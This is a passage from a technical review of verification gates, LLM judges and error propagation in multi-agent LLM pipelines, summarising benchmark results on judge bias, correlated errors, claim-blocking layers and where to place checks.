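| Benchmark | Single agent | Generic check | VeriMAP | Wrong answers VeriMAP passed | Correct answers VeriMAP failed |
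|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions on news articles) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 2.1% | 18.6% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 55.4% | 1.0% |

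VeriMAP was the most accurate on all five benchmarks, though on Olympiads it beat the single agent by only 0.4 points. With the reasoning model o3 as planner, that margin grew to 9.8 points. The generic check did worst on BigCodeBench-Hard, where the pipeline got 71.6% of tasks wrong. The check passed every one of those wrong answers, and accuracy was the same as without any check.

Passing VeriMAP's checks is weak evidence that an answer is right. On Olympiads, 58% of the final answers that passed were wrong, and on GSM8K every wrong final answer had passed. These figures cover only final answers, so they leave out errors that the checks caught and the agents then fixed. Allowing new plans after failed checks raised accuracy on Olympiads from 32.0% to 41.2%, so the checks evidently helped during the runs.

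The results for MultiHopRAG, the benchmark most like a research report, also depended on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP got 64.6% right, compared with 79.0% for the generic check and 84.4% for a single Claude agent. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is already good at a task, writing a good plan may be harder than solving the task. The strict rule for combining checks may also contribute. With GPT-4.1 as planner, MultiHopRAG tasks averaged about seven plain-language checks and almost no Python. If each of seven checks independently rejected 5% of good outputs, together they would reject about 30%.

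### How reliable are LLM judges?

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. The judge that Im tested gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases, but it wrongly passed 39.9% of all cases and wrongly failed 1.8%.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured whether judges favour their own work even when the criteria are objective. In one experiment, twelve models wrote programs and then judged whether each program would pass particular tests. The researchers ran the tests to get the correct answers, then counted how often each judge marked a failed test as passed. The last column shows a judge's error rate on failed tests for its own programs divided by its rate for programs from unrelated models, so 1 means no self-preference.

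| Judge | Correct verdicts | Wrong passes, own work relative to others' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5, the most accurate judge, had by far the strongest bias. Its ratio is high partly because it seldom passes other models' failures, so the ratio does not mean that GPT-5 usually approves its own mistakes. On a second benchmark, which tested simple instructions such as "no commas", most judges also had ratios above 1, but only two of the results were statistically clear. A gate should not use a judge where code can settle the question. For tasks like those in the programming experiment, a gate in a real pipeline could just run the tests.

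Shared mistakes could cause self-preference even when a judge doesn't recognise its own work. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread it the same way when it judges the result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this mechanism in question answering, where judges marked wrong answers as correct because they would have given the same answers. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same provider. In a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so a gate that removes the agent's name still leaves most of the bias in place.

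Some studies find too little bias to matter. *User as Code* (2026), which compares memory systems for agents, had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat all the judgments made by Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers. The rankings of the systems did not change, and on one of the two benchmarks the verdicts were almost identical. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges favoured their own model family. The amount of bias probably depends on how much the judge must work out for itself. A judge that compares an answer with a reference has less opportunity to repeat a mistake made by the model that wrote the answer.

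### When does another model help?

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of tasks. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, which came from the verifier itself, another model in its family or a model from a different family. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and generally largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

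Using a verifier from another model family helped less as the two models' solutions became more similar, and the benefit also depended on whether checking was easier than solving. Verification helped with Sudoku, where a completed grid is easy to check, and with mathematics. It helped less with questions of factual knowledge, where the verifier needs to know much the same facts as the author. Boeing's cost is such a question unless the verifier has the filing, in which case it can check the figure by finding the right line.

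In Singh and Pawar's experiment, judges from Google and DeepSeek did about as well as one from the agents' own model family. But a script had inserted the errors, so no judge was especially prone to making the same ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a judge from a different model family would help with the financial report.

Using several judges helps less than the number of votes suggests. The effective number of independent judges is roughly

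n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and n_eff equals n. If the judges always fail on the same items, ρ is 1 and n_eff is 1. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Kohli's panel did no better than its best member on one dataset and worse on the other two. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and those verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. A gate that passed only those items would hold back 68% of the total and still be wrong on about one in eleven of those it passed.

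More capable judges may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models was only 0.07.

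Hossain and colleagues found that a panel mixing leading and smaller models gave the most accurate majority vote on one of two datasets, scoring 71.3%. On the other, the three leading models scored 93.3% and the mixed panel 91.5%, because the smaller models' errors, though more independent, were much more frequent. The paper's introduction says that mixing the two groups gave the most accurate vote, but the results support this only on the first dataset. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including good judges mattered more than mixing families.

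A different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that their errors were correlated too.

Developers can measure this overlap before they rely on a panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also recommends calibrating error rates for each pairing of judge and author model, since a judge that works well on one model's output may miss more errors in another's.

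## Do gates between agents keep errors out of the final output?

Gates can keep out most of the errors that researchers insert on purpose, as long as the gates have correct information to compare with and can act on what they find. When the errors are the agents' own, checks have usually brought small gains, and some have made results worse.

### Gates in the financial pipeline

In their third experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the four-agent financial pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with 346 inserted errors across 140 questions. They compared the pipeline without checks, with a number matcher after the last agent, and with the same matcher at each of the three handoffs. When the matcher at a handoff found a wrong figure, it attached a note telling the next agent to use the corrected one.

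| | No checks | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Inserted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Neither the wrong nor the right figure in the report | 12.7% | 15.3% | 29.8% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The "neither" row is calculated from the two rows above it and assumes that no report contains both figures. With the gates, 96 of 140 reports were free of inserted errors, compared with 26 without checks. The gates made no model calls and added about 0.9 seconds per run, while each agent took three to five seconds.

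The two versions can also be compared error by error. With the gates, 163 errors disappeared that had survived without checks, and 9 survived that had not. (The appendix has these two counts the wrong way round, but only this assignment matches the survival rates.)

An error counts as surviving only if the altered number is still in the text, so the measure misses some of the error's effects. For example, if the Boeing writer leaves out "$71.2B" but keeps "8.3%" and the sentence about supply chains, the error counts as gone. An output free of inserted errors may also contain mistakes the agents made on their own, which nobody counted.

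### Does timing explain the difference?

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a pipeline's checks matters more than whether it checks at all. Their experiment does not isolate timing, because the end check could flag "$71.2B" but no agent ran afterwards to correct the report. The end check therefore could not change how many errors survived. The error survival rates with the end check and with no checks differed by 2.3 points, or eight errors, which is presumably variation between runs.

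The handoff gates therefore ran earlier than the end check and, unlike it, could get errors corrected. Separating the effects of these two differences would require an end check that sends the report back to the writer with the same kind of note. Such a check would probably find many errors, because in the first experiment, which used GPT-4o-mini, the number matcher still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text. That detection rate is hard to reconcile with Singh and Pawar's explanation that end checks fail because earlier agents have destroyed the information needed to verify a figure.

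There is still a good argument for checking early that does not depend on this experiment. Once the writer has finished, replacing the $71.2 billion leaves the 8.3% and its explanation in place, so the layer has to rerun the analyst and the writer to remove them. An end check that can send a report back might catch nearly as many errors as the gates but require more reruns to correct them.

The gates also had FinanceBench's reference values, and a company that already had such values would have little need for the researcher agent. So the 16.2% survival rate is probably close to the best that number matching can do on errors of this size. Singh and Pawar did not test alterations below 5%, and they expect gates to catch fewer of these smaller errors.

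### Why caught errors left gaps

In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error (32.7%), the wrong figure disappeared but the right one did not replace it. The gate marks the figure as refuted but leaves the editing to the next agent, a language model that may follow only half of the gate's note. In the Boeing report, for example, the analyst might drop the $71.2 billion and then discuss costs without giving any figure.

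This explains most of the gap between the 76.9% of errors that the gates caught and the 54.0% that were corrected. The agents had corrected 26.6% without any gates, so the gates account for only about half of the corrections. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the right value directly into the next agent's context. If handoffs used declared fields, as in IBM's design, software could overwrite the wrong number directly, and no model would have to follow an instruction. Singh and Pawar did not compare their gates with handoffs of that kind.

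Agents also fail to fix many of the mistakes they find in their own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents almost always checked their work, and when they reported an error, they were right 92.7% of the time. But they repaired only 49.4% of the errors they had correctly identified, with individual agents ranging from 24% to 76%.

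The gaps may also have lowered the quality scores. The evaluator rated each report's consistency without access to the correct figures, so a fluent report built on the incorrect $71.2 billion figure could outscore a correct one with a number missing. Singh and Pawar expect a measure that included accuracy to favour the gates, but they did not try one.

The scores are also too noisy to show how much the gates lowered the quality of the reports, if at all. The end check did not alter the reports, so the same process produced those in the first two columns of the table. Their average scores still differ by 0.28. Reports from the gated pipeline scored only 0.23 lower than those from the pipeline without checks. Singh and Pawar discuss a larger drop of 0.51, but they measure it from the end-check version.

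### Blocking single claims

Xie and colleagues, who modelled errors as infections, also built a governance layer to stop them. It intercepts each message between agents and leaves the connections between the agents as they are. A message goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, splits the message into single claims.
2. A small entailment model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. The layer accepts supported claims, rejects contradicted ones and marks the rest as uncertain.
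3. What happens to uncertain claims depends on the mode. Speed passes them on with a warning tag. Balanced verifies only those from influential agents, such as managers and summarisers. Strict verifies all of them, using a knowledge base and GPT-4o-mini.
4. If any claim is false, the layer holds the whole message and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
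5. After a set number of attempts, the layer removes claims that are still contradicted and sends the rest.

When the Boeing researcher first reports $71.2 billion, the layer has no confirmed figure to compare it with, so the claim is uncertain. Under Speed, the layer would tag the claim and send it to the analyst, while under Strict it would look the claim up, which helps only if the knowledge base includes the filing.

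The entailment model is included because it seldom accepts unsupported claims. On human-labelled claims, it wrongly accepted 2.3% of the unsupported ones, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini was more accurate overall. The percentages are consistent with a set of only about 52 claims, so this is weak evidence that small entailment models make better gates.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, using tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. Each run contained one false claim, either stated plainly or made to look authoritative or urgent. Each combination of conditions had 20 tasks, and each task ran twice. The paper does not name the model the agents ran on.

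They compared the three modes with other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks only which agent may hand over to which. The table gives averages over all conditions, but the token counts and times cover only runs that ended with a usable output free of the false claim.

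| Defence | Output free of the false claim | Output usable and free of it | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail kept the false claim out of most outputs, but few of the outputs were usable, probably because replacing a whole message also removes the work in it. Finished work is therefore worth measuring alongside blocked errors, since a gate that stopped every run would score 100% on blocked errors and zero on finished work.

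The token counts leave out failed runs, so they understate how many tokens the weaker defences use per usable output. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, self-reflection uses about 40,000 tokens per usable output, Speed about 24,000, Strict about 62,000 and AGrail about 181,000.

Strict used almost three times as many tokens as Speed and raised usable completion by five points. The extra verification helped in data analysis, where Strict kept the false claim out of 98.9% of outputs and Speed out of 83.1%, but not on general knowledge, where Speed did slightly better, with 92.8% against 89.4%. Speed verifies no uncertain claims, so most of the false claims must either have contradicted something already confirmed or lost their effect once tagged. An error that contradicts nothing on record, like the $71.2 billion figure, would be a harder test for Speed.

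### Weaker results in LangGraph

Some results in LangGraph were much lower than the average of at least 89%. When the false claim looked authoritative, Speed kept it out of 58.3% of outputs, Balanced 85.8% and Strict 85.0%. When it looked urgent, all three modes kept it out of 76.7%. The identical figures suggest that the remaining claims got past a step the modes share, but Xie and colleagues do not explain why the figures match.

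The averages also include plainly stated claims, which agents mostly ignore. Based on Xie and colleagues' earlier attack tests, about 93% of LangGraph outputs would be free of such a claim without any defence, compared with 92.5% to 95.8% with the layer. The layer helps mainly against disguised claims, which almost always got through LangGraph without it.

Xie and colleagues also fitted their infection model to some of these runs. In LangGraph, Speed mode reduced the spread rate from 0.42 to 0.07, and Strict mode reduced it to 0.04. The fitted decay rate was zero in both modes, so the model predicts that the claim will still spread, only more slowly. This continued spread matters more for agents that exchange messages for hours than for a pipeline that finishes in a few steps.

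All of these runs contained a false claim, so the tests do not show how often the layer damages an error-free run. They also do not show whether usable outputs were correct, because the scoring checked only for the inserted claim.

### Detection without blocking

Xie and colleagues removed parts of the layer in turn, using the Strict mode:

| Version | Output free of the false claim | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
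| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |
| Without blocking or returning messages | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| Without screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |

A layer that detected false claims but let them through did almost no better than no defence and used nearly five times as many tokens. Agents reject most plain false claims unaided, so the 2.2% result without a defence suggests that this test used mainly disguised ones.

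In both this study and Singh and Pawar's experiment, a check that could not act on the errors it found did not change the error rate. The difference between Singh and Pawar's end check and their gates may therefore come more from what each could do about an error than from when it ran. Logging a failed check or adding a warning to a dashboard should not count as protection for the current run.

### Agents that never finished

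Afoud and Wu ran a pilot with a single agent on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and did not insert errors. Each of the ten questions required four linked facts. The agent answered none of them without gates and eight with coded gates.

Those ten questions were five questions asked twice. The second pass with gates repeated the first exactly, so four out of five describes the gated result more accurately. The ungated agent failed because it never finished, not because it gave wrong answers. In the runs without a step limit, it called the same tool repeatedly until the model provider cut it off.

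The gated version also had loop controls, one of which blocks an identical action from running twice. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone could explain the difference. No version gave a wrong final answer, so the pilot cannot show whether gates stop wrong answers. It does show that a program can stop a stuck agent and report the reason, which is useful to the calling program.

In the version most like a pipeline, a planner split each question into subtasks that used one another's results. Even with gates, the agent answered only one of ten questions. Four subtasks had to share a budget of twelve steps, which left little room to retry a failed search. Wrong intermediate answers also passed the gates and caused errors in the next subtask, as in the example that ended with James Cook.

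Afoud and Wu also tried larger models informally. The agents using them did finish, but some of their fluent answers had no support in the evidence. An LLM judge rejected some of those answers after the coded gates had passed them, though Afoud and Wu give no counts.

### Switching checks off in a working system

Parashar and colleagues ran a better controlled test. Their Vestrum system had improved the software around a memory agent. They took two finished versions, switched off only the checks on intermediate results, and reran the tests on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a 2026 model.

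| Benchmark | Original software | Vestrum, checks off | Vestrum, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraHorizon (working out hidden rules; score out of 100) | 56.5 | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| LoCoMo (questions about long conversations) | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.1% |

Scores fell on both benchmarks in each of three repetitions, and the checks accounted for about half of Vestrum's improvement. On LoCoMo the difference is about 18 of 956 questions. The check there compares claims with retrieved text when the system combines answers to sub-questions, a step that resembles a handoff. It ran on only 12–13% of questions and edited claims on 4–5%.

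The comparison may somewhat overstate how much the checks help. Vestrum's other components were developed with the checks in place, so they may work worse when the checks are removed than components developed without checks would.

Development of the UltraHorizon check also showed that a gate can block work without improving it. The gate checks the agent's draft rule against logged observations and holds the rule back if they conflict. When an early version ran alone, the agent submitted an answer in only two of six episodes because it could not write a rule that passed. Once the agent also received tables of its observations, it submitted an answer in five of six, but a repeat run only matched the score without the gate. A different gate, which required more evidence before the agent could answer, held up every episode and lowered the score from 36.7 to 26.7.

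### Auditors of finished answers

The auditors described earlier, which re-examined every finished answer, broke more answers than they fixed, but the difference could be due to chance. If an auditor were equally likely to fix or break an answer, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42% of the time, and one at least as uneven as six to two about 29% of the time.

Parashar and colleagues also report evidence in favour of auditors. When they limited one auditor to questions about counts and states, and told it to keep the draft unless the raw record contradicted it, it fixed six answers and broke four. On LoCoMo, complete runs with two auditors scored 82.2%, against 80.3% for the version kept in Vestrum. Parashar and colleagues give more weight to the comparison within each question, because complete runs also differ in other ways. That is reasonable, but the evidence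 against auditors then comes from very few changed answers.

The auditors ran on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2024 and 2025, so a current model might do better. One auditor made six LoCoMo answers worse. Three of these had been correct, but the auditor replaced them with a statement that the material could not confirm them. An auditor told to look for unsupported claims may object to good answers when it doesn't find the support for them.

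### Other tests without inserted errors

*Meta-Agent* (2026) has one of the clearer positive results among tests with several agents. The system, which mainly used GPT-4o-mini, builds a team of agents from a task description and checks their intermediate results. On DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning over a passage, removing the checks lowered the score by 7.1 points, while removing the planning step lowered it by 3.5. The system's gains were smaller on easier benchmarks, where a single attempt already did well. In Xu and colleagues' tests of VeriMAP, covered in the previous section, the agents also made their own errors, and VeriMAP's gain over a generic check ranged from 0.6 to 12.2 points.

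*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a verifier that checks an agent's claims in the background and returns any refutation, with a counterexample, at the agent's next call. Agents completed more tasks with the verifier in all three domains tested. On one mathematics problem, the agent first reached the same wrong value with and without the verifier, but found the right answer after the verifier refuted that value. Such specific objections may help with the repair problem in the terminal agents.

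*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports almost no improvement from checking a coding agent's steps. The agent proposed several actions at each step, and a verifier scored them. With three candidates per step, the share of tasks solved rose from 75.5% to 76.2%, at 2.16 times the cost. With five, it was 76.0%, at 2.32 times the cost. The verifier cut the average number of steps from 46.4 to between 36 and 38, but this saving did not offset the cost of checking. When the agent knew about the verifier and could call it as a tool, it solved only about 70% of tasks.

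### When stopping an agent does harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a critic that predicts whether an agent is about to fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that, given one failing run and one successful run, it rated the failing run as more at risk 94% of the time. Yet interventions based on its predictions lowered one model's success rate by 26 percentage points and hardly changed another's. In at least 26 of every 100 runs by the first model, the interventions must have caused a failure where the model would otherwise have succeeded.

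Their explanation is that an intervention can rescue a failing run but can also disrupt one that was going well. The effect on the success rate can be written as

change = f·c·r − (1 − f)·a·d

where f is the share of runs that would fail without the gate, c is the share of those that the gate catches, and r is the share of caught runs that the agent then repairs. On the other side, a is the share of good runs that the gate wrongly stops, and d is the share of those that the interruption ruins.

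The gate from the previous section catches 75% of faulty work and wrongly stops 5% of good work. If agents repair half of the faults it finds, as the terminal agents did on average, and half of the wrong stops ruin a run, the gate raises the success rate only when more than about 6% of runs would fail without it. If 10% would fail, it raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points. If only 2% would fail, it lowers the rate by 1.7 points.

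This fits the pattern that Vasudev and colleagues found across benchmarks. Intervening did nothing or caused harm on tasks where agents usually succeeded, and it added 2.8 points on ALFWorld, a benchmark where they often failed. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on 50 tasks before deployment to estimate whether intervention will help or harm. A trial that size would detect a loss of 26 points but could easily miss a loss of two or three.

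### Why inserted and natural errors give different results

Researchers insert errors deliberately so that they know what is wrong and can count what remains. But this also makes the errors easier for a gate to catch. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, each error reached the first gate as a plain number, which that gate was built to check, and it alone caught 75.4% of them. Agents also leave things out, use the wrong definition of a cost, or give explanations that no source supports, and a gate that only matches numbers catches none of these errors.

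The benchmark for *Maat* (2026), a system of coded checks at handoffs, is built around particular faults, such as an invented discount that leads to a wrong invoice. Because these faults were foreseen, the benchmark can confirm that the rules work, but it cannot measure how many unforeseen faults get through.

The two kinds of study also measure different things, which makes the gap between their results look larger than it is. Singh and Pawar's gates removed about 73% of the errors that would otherwise have reached the report, and every question had two or three errors. If 10% of reports in ordinary use contained one such error, the same gates would reduce that to 2.7%. That improvement of about seven percentage points is close to the larger gains in the studies of natural errors. If only 1% of reports contained one, the improvement would be less than one percentage point, and false alarms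 on the other 99% could outweigh it.

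## Where should checks go when not every step can be checked?

Checks that only run code use little enough compute to run at every handoff, but a check that calls a language model can take far more time and money than the work it examines. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, tested several kinds of model-based check. Checking a single output multiplied the time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2, compared with no check. The agents ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one kind of check used a 70-billion-parameter model, so the ratios would probably be lower for agents that already run on a large model.

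More checking did not reliably improve accuracy. One kind of check collects several answers to the same question and looks for the majority answer. On a set of tool-use tasks, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 39.7% when a judge model wrote a new answer from the collected ones, and rose to 71.4% when it picked one of them. Developers who cannot run such checks at every step have to choose where to put them.

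### Two conflicting recommendations

Singh and Pawar recommend starting with the first handoff. In their financial pipeline, the gate after the researcher caught 75.4% of the inserted errors, the gate after the analyst 51.7%, and the gate after the writer 10.7%. They consider the last gate not worth running when resources are limited.

Ro and colleagues recommend checking the last agent first, then the first agent, and then the agents in between, starting with those that combine the most inputs. They based this order on fault injection, in three steps:

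1. They ran a workflow normally and recorded the final answer.
2. They inserted a fault at one agent. In 53% of cases they replaced its output with a faulty one, in 29% they changed its instructions, and in 19% they removed some or all of the earlier context. These proportions come from Cemri and colleagues' counts of real failures.
3. They reran all the later agents and measured how much the accuracy of the final answer changed.

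An agent's vulnerability is the average of this change over all the faults inserted at that agent. Ro and colleagues repeated the procedure at each agent in more than 100 workflows, producing over 15,000 traces. They set the models' temperature to zero to reduce random variation between runs. Faults in the last agent did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle agents did the least because later agents often corrected them.

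### Why the results differ

Singh and Pawar inserted errors only into the researcher's output, so their results for the later gates cover only what was left of those errors. If the writer invents the explanation about supply chains, a gate after the researcher cannot catch it because that gate has already run. The experiment shows where to catch an error introduced at the start, but not how much a later check helps when every agent can make mistakes.

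Ro and colleagues inserted faults at every position, but their main result follows partly from the experiment's design. Replacing the last agent's output with a wrong answer makes the final answer wrong, and more than half of their faults were of this kind. They also measured how much damage a fault does but not how often each agent makes one, so an agent that almost never fails could still rank as the most vulnerable.

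The final outputs also differ. Ro and colleagues tested their workflow on problems in mathematics, programming or instruction-following, where a checker that has the question can often assess the answer directly. The financial pipeline produces several hundred words of prose, in which the original figure may have become a percentage or a phrase. Ro and colleagues' checks could also revise the final output, but Singh and Pawar's end check could not change anything.

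Ro and colleagues found that their placement order gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks on the same budget. They did not compare it with an order that starts at the first agent, so only the fault injection results support prioritizing the last agent over the first.

### Why three gates caught little more than one

The falling rates for the three gates overstate how quickly errors become hard to catch. Singh and Pawar divide by all 346 inserted errors, including those no longer in the text, as they did in their first experiment. The last column below corrects for this, assuming that a gate flagged only errors still in the text.

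| Gate after | Caught, of all inserted errors | Still in the text at that point | Caught, of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

By this measure, the gate after the analyst did almost as well as the one after the researcher. The gate after the writer still did clearly worse, but most of the 89.3% of errors that Singh and Pawar count as escaping it were no longer present when it ran.

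Singh and Pawar use the same rates to predict how many errors get through a whole pipeline. If sₖ is the share of errors that gate k does not catch, their formula for n agents is

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

For their pipeline this gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, an estimate that no gate catches 10.6% of errors. In the measurements, all three gates missed 23.1% of errors, more than twice the prediction. They instead compare the prediction with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final report, and attribute the difference to gates missing numbers that agents had rounded or reformatted. The 16.2% can leave out errors that no gate caught, because an agent can drop an error before the final report.

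The formula fails because it treats each gate as an independent chance to catch an error. The first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors, which left 85. If the later gates had been independent of it, they would have caught about 57% of those, or 48 errors, but they caught five. All three gates used the same reference values and the same matching rule, so if a figure's format let it past one gate, it would probably get past the others too.

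Nearly everything the second gate flagged was therefore an error the first had already flagged that was still in the analyst's text. Repeating the correction may still have helped. With gates, the share of errors in the text fell from 70.2% after the analyst to 24.6% after the writer. Without them, it fell from 92.2% to 65.9%. The writer may have been acting on the second gate's note, or on the first gate's note if the analyst had passed it on. Singh and Pawar say that the first gate is worth more than the other two combined, which is true of first detections. But they never ran the pipeline with only the first gate, so nobody knows how many errors it would have removed alone.

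Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains mathematically why repeated checks add so little. Some errors are harder for a given kind of check to catch. These get past the first check, so the second receives a harder set of errors than the first did. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are initially wrong, each check on its own would miss 30% of the wrong answers, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3.

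| Number of gates | Accepted answers that are wrong, if gates are independent | Accepted answers that are wrong, with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |

By Han's formula, the second gate in this example lets through 51% of the errors that reach it, and the third lets through 62%. If a tenth of the errors were of a type that this kind of check never catches, about 9% of the accepted answers would be wrong no matter how many gates the developer added.

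Han tested the theory only on synthetic data. The theory also assumes that all the gates check the same unchanged item, but agents in a pipeline rewrite the text between gates. Han's practical advice still fits Singh and Pawar's results: add a check that uses a different model family, medium or source of evidence, rather than another copy of the first check. If the Boeing pipeline had a number matcher after the researcher, a later check on whether the filing supports the writer's explanation would help more than a second number matcher.

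### Where errors start in ordinary runs

Both placement studies inserted their own errors, whereas Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find where the errors had started. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two sources, the median starting point was 18% of the way through. In a four-agent pipeline with steps of equal length, that would be in the first step, the researcher's.

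This favours early checks, but the method is biased towards early faults because Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. Human annotators had marked the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs, placing it later than the recorded fault in 37 and earlier in 11. Wang and colleagues used a language model for all their annotation, checked those 11 cases by hand, and describe a broader human check as a next step. They also found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of the 95 runs, so a perfect check on the first fault would not have been enough in those runs.

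In 13 runs the fault came before any agent had begun the actual work. Typically, a manager agent had passed its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. A check for this need only compare the manager's brief with the user's request. When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the task input that all agents received, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

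For coding agents, the evidence favours checks near the end. *SWE-VERIFIER*, the study in which checking every step barely helped, reports that agents solved 76.6% of tasks when they were checked only while finishing their work, which covered 4% of steps. They solved 75.0% when every fifth step was checked, which covered 21% of steps, and 75.5% without any checks. Chance may explain some of these small differences, but a coding agent can run its program just before it finishes, which gives a late check evidence that was not available earlier. Late checks don't have this advantage for a financial report, which does not become easier to check as the agents rewrite it.

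### Steps that combine inputs

Both recommendations favor checking steps that merge the work of several agents. Ro and colleagues found that agents with more inputs were more vulnerable, while the number of agents that received their output made little difference. Singh and Pawar advise a gate wherever parallel branches meet, and another before any agent writes to long-term memory, because any mistake stored there would be passed on to every agent that later reads it. They did not test either gate placement. The Boeing pipeline has no merging step, but it would if separate researchers extracted costs, sales and debts for one analyst.

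When several agents answer the same question, a developer can save money by checking only some of the combined answers. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) shows when it is a mistake to choose the close votes, which seem the obvious ones to check. In the paper's model, nine agents vote yes or no, and each is wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, they all rely on the same bad evidence, and each is wrong 90% of the time.

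All nine agents are right in 0.9 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 12.1% of cases and all nine are wrong in 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.9%, so about 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. If 24% of cases can be checked, checking close votes leaves 9.98% of final verdicts wrong, checking at random leaves 9.41%, and checking where the expected benefit is greatest, starting with unanimous votes, leaves 6.73%. When bad evidence misleads each agent 80% of the time instead of 90%, close votes are the best to check.

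These are exact calculations on invented votes, not tests with real agents. A developer would need labelled examples to know which situation applies. The reasoning matters for any pipeline whose agents all read the same document, since they may agree only because they all repeat a mistake in it.

### Running ahead while a check finishes

A slow check delays every agent that waits for it. Sherlock avoids much of this delay through speculative execution, which means starting the next agents before the check has finished. If the output passes the check, the system keeps their work. If the output fails, the system discards everything built on it and reruns those agents on the corrected version.

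Suppose each agent in the Boeing pipeline takes 4 seconds and a model-based check on the researcher's output takes 10. If the analyst waits for the check, the report takes 26 seconds. If the analyst and writer run during the check, the report takes 18 seconds. The reviewer still waits for the check to end, because Sherlock starts only those agents whose combined running time fits within the check. If the check fails, the two early runs are wasted and the report takes 26 seconds again.

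The expected cost of running ahead is

expected waste = (1 − m) × cost of the agents run ahead and any checks on them

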